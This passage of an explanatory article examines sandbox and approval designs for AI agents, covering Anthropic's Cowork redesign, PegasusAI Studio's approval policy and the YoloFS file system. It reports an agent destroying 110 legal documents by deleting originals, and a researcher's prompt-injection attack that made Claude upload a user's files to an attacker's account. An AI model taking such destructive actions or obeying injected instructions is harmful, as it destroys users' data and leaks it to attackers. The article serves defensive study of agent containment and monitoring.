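Vendors run into these faults too, and Anthropic redesigned Claude Cowork partly because of them. Cowork does general office work in a folder that the user selects. Anthropic didn't think Cowork's users should have to judge shell commands, so it gave the product a fixed boundary instead of relying on their approval. In the first version, the entire agent ran inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. It could access only the selected folder and Claude's settings folder on the disk, and the user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine.

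Anthropic saw a security advantage in Cowork's design, which had no process outside the sandbox to decide which commands to confine, so nothing could grant the agent an exception. Claude Code has such a process, and a prompt injection or a tired user can lead it to run a command unconfined.

The drawback was that Cowork's agent couldn't start unless the virtual machine did. When the machine failed to start, the user was left with a frozen program and no explanation. One of the 290 reports describes such a failure on Windows. Anthropic has since moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine and left code execution inside, so Claude can now respond and help find the fault when the machine fails.

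Anthropic considers the redesign's effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still restricts which files and addresses the agent's code can reach. That reasoning is convincing for the code itself. But in the first design nothing outside the virtual machine could grant exceptions, while the new one relies on the outer program being well written.

Anthropic moved the local tool servers out of the virtual machine for different reasons. They were harder to audit inside it, and updates to the virtual machine could break the libraries they depended on. Some also had to communicate with programs on the user's computer, such as a database, which they could not do from inside. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software the user installs, and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. The tools now work, but the virtual machine no longer limits what they can do.

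The virtual machine also caused a less expected problem for companies' security departments. Many of them run monitoring software on every employee's computer to watch for signs of an attack. The software could detect Cowork only as a single process and couldn't inspect activity inside the virtual machine, because the isolation that contained Claude also blocked the monitoring. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but admits that this isn't the same as live monitoring. The person using Cowork might never notice this limitation, but it could be enough for a security department to refuse the product.

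The virtual machine also can't protect a folder that the user has given the agent access to. In another of the 290 reports, Cowork copied what turned out to be empty placeholders for files stored in iCloud, then deleted the originals, destroying 110 legal documents. Anthropic offers a setting that lets the agent read and write files in a folder but not delete them. This would probably have saved the documents, but it also prevents the agent from clearing out old files.

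Anthropic's Cowork has to reach the company's own servers, so they were on its allowlist. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. An earlier proxy that Anthropic built had failed to prevent this. A new one lets through only requests that carry the session's own credentials. Legitimate requests still work, so users see no loss, but Anthropic had to build and maintain another piece of software.

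### Saving prompts for riskier actions

Other designers have tried to keep permission prompts but use them more selectively. PegasusAI Studio is a website where scientists use coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, to build and run large computations on shared machines. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval policy that the designers adjusted after trying it out.

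The agent may edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. Writes anywhere else in the home directory always need approval, because the agent could otherwise alter a shell startup file or its own permission settings. Submitting a computation to the shared machines also needs approval, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine shell commands. Reading logs and documentation never needs approval, so the agent can look for faults quickly.

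An agent can still get a good deal done without administrator rights and with rules requiring the user's approval. In one case, scientists wanted to reconstruct the Event Horizon Telescope's images of the black hole in the galaxy M87. The first two attempts failed, partly because the software had to be packaged into containers without administrator rights. Three of the four packages hadn't built properly. With the user's approval, the agent repaired the packages and resubmitted the computation. All 55 jobs succeeded less than an hour after the first failure, and the user had typed only two messages.

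Thareja and colleagues chose this case themselves, and most of Studio's users so far have been its developers and collaborators who already knew the underlying software. They haven't compared their policy with a stricter or looser one. They also haven't let agents take any class of riskier action unattended, such as resubmitting a repaired computation, because they first want evidence that agents can do it without correction. To collect that evidence, Studio asks the user after a failed computation is rerun whether the assistant's suggestion fixed it. The designers limit how often the question appears so that users don't learn to dismiss it. They had no answers to analyse when they wrote the paper.

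*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the source of the 290 reports, proposes a different remedy, a file system called YoloFS. It keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and asks for permission when a command touches something sensitive, such as a file outside the project. In a test on 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code stopped for the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded on almost every task both ways. Codex also averaged 0.4 stops, but needed 1.8 tool calls per task against about 1.1, because it often tried a command in its sandbox, failed, and ran it again after the user approved.

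A second test used 11 ordinary-looking commands with hidden destructive effects, such as a code checker that deletes source files. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in ten. With YoloFS, which listed the changed files after each command, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three it took the changes for normal, so the files were safe only if the user spotted the problem in the final review. People miss many faults in that review and might miss a deleted folder too, though that is easier to see than a subtle bug. The test projects had at most 41 lines of code, and a list of changes after a real build could run to thousands of files.
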